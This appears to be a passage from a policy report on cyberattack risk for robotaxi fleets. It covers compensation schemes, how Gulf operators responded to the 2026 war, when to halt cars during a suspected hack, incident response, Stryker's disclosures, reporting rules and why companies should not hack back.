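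Researchers at the universities of Exeter and Sheffield Hallam have proposed a compensation scheme for hacked vehicles. According to *Who Pays if Self-Driving Cars Are Hacked?* (Pinnace, 2021), insurers would jointly compensate the victims of low-cost hacks, and a government-guaranteed fund would compensate the victims of high-cost ones. Matthew Channon, the lead author, argues that nobody can measure the risk of a hack and that leaving manufacturers to pay for a mass attack would disrupt innovation. The wide range of premiums for the example fleet supports his first point. His second is also an argument for a subsidy, because the government guarantee would move part of the cost of connected cars from the companies that profit from them to taxpayers.

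### Whether public cover makes companies careless

The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. If a public fund paid for all harm from state attacks, the example company would have less reason to spend $400,000 a year on a second signature. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance when it was attacked, and other companies may have concluded that a large enough employer can count on help.

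The objection is strong for losses a company could pay itself but weaker for larger ones, because a bankrupt company has nothing more to lose. A fund that covers only losses beyond the company's assets and insurance therefore does little to reduce its incentive to be careful, and it compensates victims for losses that would otherwise go unpaid. Private insurers can also require security measures before they sell cover, and they would keep doing so for the losses they insure.

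Cheap public cover would still put too many badly designed fleets on the road, because fares would not reflect the risk. A levy could correct some of this. Suppose a fund charged each car $1 a year for every car that the same signing key could reach. An undivided fleet of 1,000 cars would pay $1 million a year, while one split into four equal groups with separate keys would pay $250,000. The $1 rate is arbitrary, and nobody knows enough about the risk to set it precisely, but a government could still use such a levy to give companies a reason to divide their fleets.

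A good scheme would pay injured people first, whoever the attacker was, and leave attribution until later. It would recover the money from the company up to a fixed amount, or in full if the company had lied about its security. It would not replace the company's lost fares. The company would therefore still lose heavily from a successful attack, and the 12 injured people would not have to wait for a government to name the state responsible.

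## Deciding what to do when an attack or a war begins

A robotaxi company has to decide on the first day of a war, or in the minutes after an alarm, whether to keep its cars running, restrict them or take them off the road. Three Chinese companies faced this choice in the Gulf in March 2026.

### What robotaxi companies did in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The next day WeRide suspended its robotaxis in Dubai and gave no date for their return, as Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. The service had opened to the public only in December, according to WeRide (2026).

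| Company | What it paused | What it kept running | When the paused work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide | Public rides in Dubai, from March 1 | Public rides in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh | By March 6 |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | Tests across the United Arab Emirates, by March 3 | Commercial rides in Abu Dhabi | Unclear; driverless rides in Dubai began in August |
| Pony AI | Road tests in Dubai and Doha | No public service to run | Doha on March 2; Dubai unclear |

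The companies' stated reasons for the suspensions were mostly about missiles. In *China's Top Three Robotaxi Firms Suspend Some Services in Middle East*, Huang quoted a WeRide employee who said staff were working from home to reduce the risk from attacks and falling debris. WeRide moved its Dubai cars into indoor parking lots. Baidu cited transport safety and said it had coordinated with local authorities. Pony AI promised to resume in Dubai "at an appropriate time", according to The Star's *WeRide halts robotaxis in Dubai as Iran war intensifies*.

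Service resumed quickly. Wallstreetcn's *After enduring the Middle East conflict, WERIDE-W's Robotaxi in Dubai has resumed* (2026) attributes this to supplies and evacuation plans that WeRide had prepared before the war, though its source is people close to the company. By April 2, WeRide and Uber were running cars in Dubai without a safety monitor on board and had added a route in Riyadh, according to Semafor's *Gulf countries roll out more autonomous taxis* (2026). Baidu and Uber started their own driverless service in Dubai in August, according to Cabral's *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai* (2026).

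These companies had an easier decision than the example company would. WeRide had about 150 cars across three cities, so it could find indoor parking for the ones in Dubai. Its Dubai cars apparently still carried safety monitors in early March, so the pause also protected those employees.

Satellite interference could explain the suspensions, since armies jam signals near war zones, but this is a guess because none of the three companies gave it as a reason. WeRide's continued service in Abu Dhabi is only weak evidence against interference, because jamming can be local. A network failure is less likely, since the WeRide employee said Dubai's electricity and internet were normal.

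### Running, restricting or halting the example fleet

Suppose the example company notices suspicious use of an administrator's account during the evening peak. The account controls one of the company's four groups of cars, and that group has 200 cars on the road. If the user is an intruder, they will send the false update from the liability example at a random moment in the next two hours and injure 12 people.

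| Choice | Time until the cars are off the road or stationary | Injuries the choice itself might cause | Injuries from the attack if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | – | 0 | 12 |
| Finish trips, then park | Up to 30 minutes | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Pull over now | Up to 3 minutes | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Stop in the lane | Seconds | 3 | About 0 |

The third column is a judgment. The last column follows from the timing. If cars leave the road steadily over 30 minutes, the average car stays exposed for 15 of the 120 minutes, and 12.5% of 12 injuries is 1.5. The company should pick the choice with the lowest expected number of injuries:

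$$E = C + p \times R$$

*C* is the number of injuries the choice itself causes, *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, and *R* is the number of injuries the attack would still cause. On these figures, the company should keep the cars running if *p* is below about 1%, let them finish their trips and park if *p* is between 1% and 30%, and make them pull over at once if *p* is above 30%. Stopping in the lane is never the best choice, because 200 cars stopping in traffic is close to what the attacker wants.

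A company that follows this rule will fairly often park its cars for a false alarm, because an alarm with a 1% chance of being real is wrong 99 times in 100. It might lose about a thousand trips in an evening each time. Managers will be tempted to wait for proof, so they should set the threshold in advance, when nobody is losing fares.

The calculation assumes that the cars still respond to commands and can pull over safely. It also leaves out the harm to patients whose ambulances cannot get through, which is another reason to clear the lanes. The company and the city should agree beforehand on parking places away from hospital entrances and fire stations. If the alarm concerns only one group of cars, the other three groups can keep running and collect stranded passengers, unless the suspicious account also has access to them.

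The decision is harder when a war begins without any alarm. If the company took all 1,000 cars off the road for two weeks, at 20 trips per car per day, it would cancel 280,000 trips. If each trip is five miles and human drivers injure two more people per million miles than robotaxis do, moving all the trips to human drivers would cause about three extra injuries. The high estimate for a successful attack was 20% in a year of conflict. Even if a third of that risk fell in those two weeks, the chance would be about 7%, and an attack that injured 12 people would add 0.8 expected injuries. On these assumptions, the risk of hacking alone doesn't justify a long halt, but missiles or a hack that crashed the cars at speed could change that result.

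Restricting the service is usually the better response to a war. If the company ran 400 cars instead of 800, the chance that a complete stoppage blocks a given kilometer of downtown road would fall from 36% to 11%. The company could also avoid military bases, ports and data centers, postpone all but urgent updates, close contractor accounts that nobody needs that week, and bring in more retrieval crews. Emergency services are likely to be busy then, so keeping roads clear matters more than usual.

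### Who may order a halt

If only one manager can halt a company's cars, the command is useless when that manager is asleep at 3 a.m., but if any employee can halt them, an intruder needs only one password. The attackers who erased Stryker's computers used the company's own device management tool. Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026) points out that the tool can be set to require a second administrator's approval for such commands, which would have made a mass erasure much harder.

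Suppose each manager has a 90% chance of responding within two minutes, and each manager's approval device has a 1% chance of being stolen or copied in a year.

| Approval needed | Chance that the company can halt the fleet in two minutes | Yearly chance that an intruder can |
|---|---|---|
| One named manager | 90% | 1% |
| Any one of four managers | 99.99% | 4% |
| Both of two named managers | 81% | 0.01% |
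| Any two of four managers | 99.6% | 0.06% |

Approval is more likely to be available, and harder to steal, when any two of four managers can give it than when it depends on one. The figures are correct only if thefts are independent, which they are not if all four managers approve through the same login system. The devices they use to approve should therefore work separately from the company's ordinary accounts.

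Because the cars' permission to drive expires after 30 minutes unless renewed, the company has a second way to halt the fleet, which works even if nobody can send a command. An intruder could misuse it by blocking renewals, but the cars would then finish their trips and park. A company can similarly limit the damage from a stolen halt command if its cars accept only fleet-wide halts that let them finish their trips and park.

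### The first hours of a suspected attack

1. **Isolate the back end.** Staff close the routes that carry updates and bulk commands, and suspend the suspicious accounts. They keep a separate link open for car locations, passenger calls and remote advice.
2. **Move the cars to a safe place.** Cars with valid software finish their trips or pull over. Crews go first to any that block an emergency route.
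3. **Free the passengers.** Staff tell each passenger whether to get out or wait, because an unlocked door is little help beside fast traffic.
4. **Preserve evidence.** Technicians copy the server logs and the storage of several cars before anyone reinstalls software, because a rollback could erase the malicious code.
5. **Tell the authorities.** The company contacts the police, the cybersecurity agency, the vehicle regulator and its insurers.
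6. **Restore in stages.** The company restarts 10 cars, then 100, then the rest.

Isolation comes first because a parked car can still receive a harmful update. But if a company's cars need the back end to pull over, disconnecting it would strand them, so the company has to test beforehand whether they can pull over without it. City dispatchers should also get a map of the stopped cars within minutes, well before the formal reports in step 5. In San Francisco, dispatchers had to wait on hold to reach Waymo.

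Restoring the fleet may be slow if the intruder copied a signing key. Cars couldn't tell a replacement key signed by the company from one signed by the intruder, so technicians may have to install the new key by hand. If ten technicians each handle four cars an hour, they need just over six hours for a group of 250 cars and 25 hours for an undivided fleet of 1,000.

### What Stryker told the public, and when

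Stryker left an unusually full record of what it said after the attack on March 11, 2026. That day it filed a *Form 8-K* (2026) with the US securities regulator, describing a global disruption and acknowledging that it did not know how long recovery would take. On March 12 its security chief briefed some customers, and a second *Form 8-K* (2026) summarized the briefing for investors.

| Time after the attack | What Stryker disclosed | What a robotaxi company could say at that stage |
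|---|---|---|
| Same day | The disruption, and that its full extent was unknown | Which areas to avoid, what passengers should do, and the time of the next update |
| 1–2 days | Answers about individual products | Which groups of cars are running and whether doors and emergency calls work |
| 12 days | Corrections to its early statements | What outside investigators have checked, and what the company got wrong |
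| 29 days | A material effect on the first quarter; systems restored | How many people were hurt, what failed and what has changed |

Stryker's early statements were too confident, and would have held up better if the company had said it was still investigating. In a third *Form 8-K* (2026) on March 23, it corrected the claim about malware and acknowledged that the disruption went beyond the Microsoft systems it had first named.

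Stryker's statements about individual products were more useful, because a hospital needs to know about the devices it uses. Stryker explained that one system for counting surgical sponges could work without Wi-Fi for up to 30 days. But it said on March 12 that LIFENET, which sends heart readings from ambulances to hospitals, was functioning normally, while Maryland's emergency medical agency told hospitals that LIFENET was "non-functional in most parts of the state", according to SecureWorld's *Iran-Linked Hacktivist Group Hits Stryker in Destructive Wiper Attack* (2026). Both statements may have been true, because some hospitals had disconnected from a system that still worked, which left paramedics unable to send them readings. A robotaxi company should report whether people can get a ride, as well as whether its cars work.

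Stryker restored ordering and shipping before less urgent systems, while sales staff took some orders by hand. Electronic ordering and most manufacturing were back by late March, according to MassDevice. The company still missed analysts' expectations for the quarter, and its shares fell more than 3% the morning after it reported its results (Newmarker (2026), in *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance*).

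### Reporting deadlines in late 2026

| Rule | Deadline | Does it cover a robotaxi fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Four business days after the company decides that an incident is material | Only through a listed owner |
| US critical infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Not yet in force; probably, if the final rule resembles the proposal |
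| US vehicle defect rules | Five working days after the manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists | Yes, if the security flaw is a safety defect |
| EU network security law (NIS2) | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | Carmakers, yes; operators, depending on how a country classifies them |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | At least once a year, sooner if relevant | The vehicle manufacturer, but not an operator that only runs the cars |

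The securities deadline starts when the company judges the incident material, not when the attack happens. The company may not unreasonably delay that judgment. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure for national security. Stryker made its judgment public on April 9, four weeks after it voluntarily told investors about the attack. Materiality depends on the size of the listed company. An attack that stopped every Waymo might be too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders, in which case this rule would not require a report.

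The critical infrastructure rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The 2024 proposal covered most companies above small-business size in critical sectors, including transport. But many commenters asked for a narrower scope, and the final text is not public (*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

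NIS2 lists carmakers and operators of "intelligent transport systems" but not taxi companies. A robotaxi operator should ask the national authority before any attack whether it counts as an intelligent transport system operator, because the 24-hour reporting deadline leaves little time to settle this afterward. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began in September 2026, excludes type-approved vehicles but may cover a separately sold app or charger.

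NIS2 requires a warning within 24 hours, which is probably the shortest deadline a fleet will face, but no rule in the table guarantees that an ambulance dispatcher learns about blocked streets in time. A city can make it a condition of the permit that the fleet notify dispatchers within ten minutes.

### What a government can do for the company

Government warnings to companies usually describe a group of attackers or a whole sector. A taxi company that learns hackers are targeting transport companies still doesn't know which account to close. Warnings are still useful if the company has decided in advance how to respond to each kind, such as by postponing updates.

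Technical help can arrive quickly. By the day after the attack, CISA had begun assisting Stryker. Ireland, home to Stryker's largest hub outside the United States, was also helping through its cybersecurity center, and the company was in contact with the FBI and the White House. A robotaxi company may get less attention, particularly if hackers have hit hospitals in the same week. In September 2026, CISA also still had hundreds of critical vacancies that it was about to fill (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The example company should hire its own investigators in advance and treat government help as an addition.

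Companies sometimes hesitate to share technical details because they fear lawsuits. Under certain conditions, an American law protects them when they share information about threats, but the protection expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

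Retaliation is the government's decision, and it may do little for the victim. Seizing the websites of Stryker's attackers hindered their publicity but did not restore any computers. Charges over NotPetya came more than three years after the attack. A government might also respond with a cyber operation or a military strike, and the other side could then retaliate against more companies.

### Why the company should not strike back

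In the United States, a company that broke into its attackers' servers to shut them down would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Neither that law nor Britain's Computer Misuse Act has an exception for a victim acting in self-defense. A bill to create a limited American exception, first introduced in 2017, did not pass.

Supporters of such an exception argue that governments act slowly and that attackers currently face little risk. Both points fairly describe the NotPetya case. But the server that appears to be attacking a taxi fleet may be a hospital server that the attackers hijacked, or the clues pointing to it may be false.

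Deleting a stolen signing key from the thief's server would not make the fleet safe, because the thief may have another copy. It is perhaps the most tempting reason to enter another network, since it seems to hurt nobody else, but the company has to replace the key anyway and can do that without entering one.

During a war, an employee who strikes back by damaging one side's military systems to help the other could also count as taking a direct part in hostilities and lose protection from attack. The company can lawfully block hostile traffic, close accounts and watch an intruder inside its own network. It can leave any further action to the police.

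### Naming the attacker

A company may want to blame a foreign state for an attack because being breached by a military is less embarrassing than being breached by an amateur. But its cyber policy may exclude state-backed attacks, and the insurer could use the company's own press release, or a government's accusation, as evidence that the exclusion applies. Stryker was careful about this in March, referring only to "the purported threat actors" even as it thanked the government for seizing their websites.

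The company's legal interests also conflict. Its defense in an American negligence case is stronger if the attacker was a state that nobody could have kept out, but its insurance claim is stronger if the attacker was an ordinary criminal gang. It cannot safely argue both, because the plaintiffs' lawyers and the insurer's lawyers may each obtain what it told the other side. In public, it should describe what happened to the cars and let investigators identify the attacker. It should give the police, regulators and insurers the same evidence, including any that points to a state.
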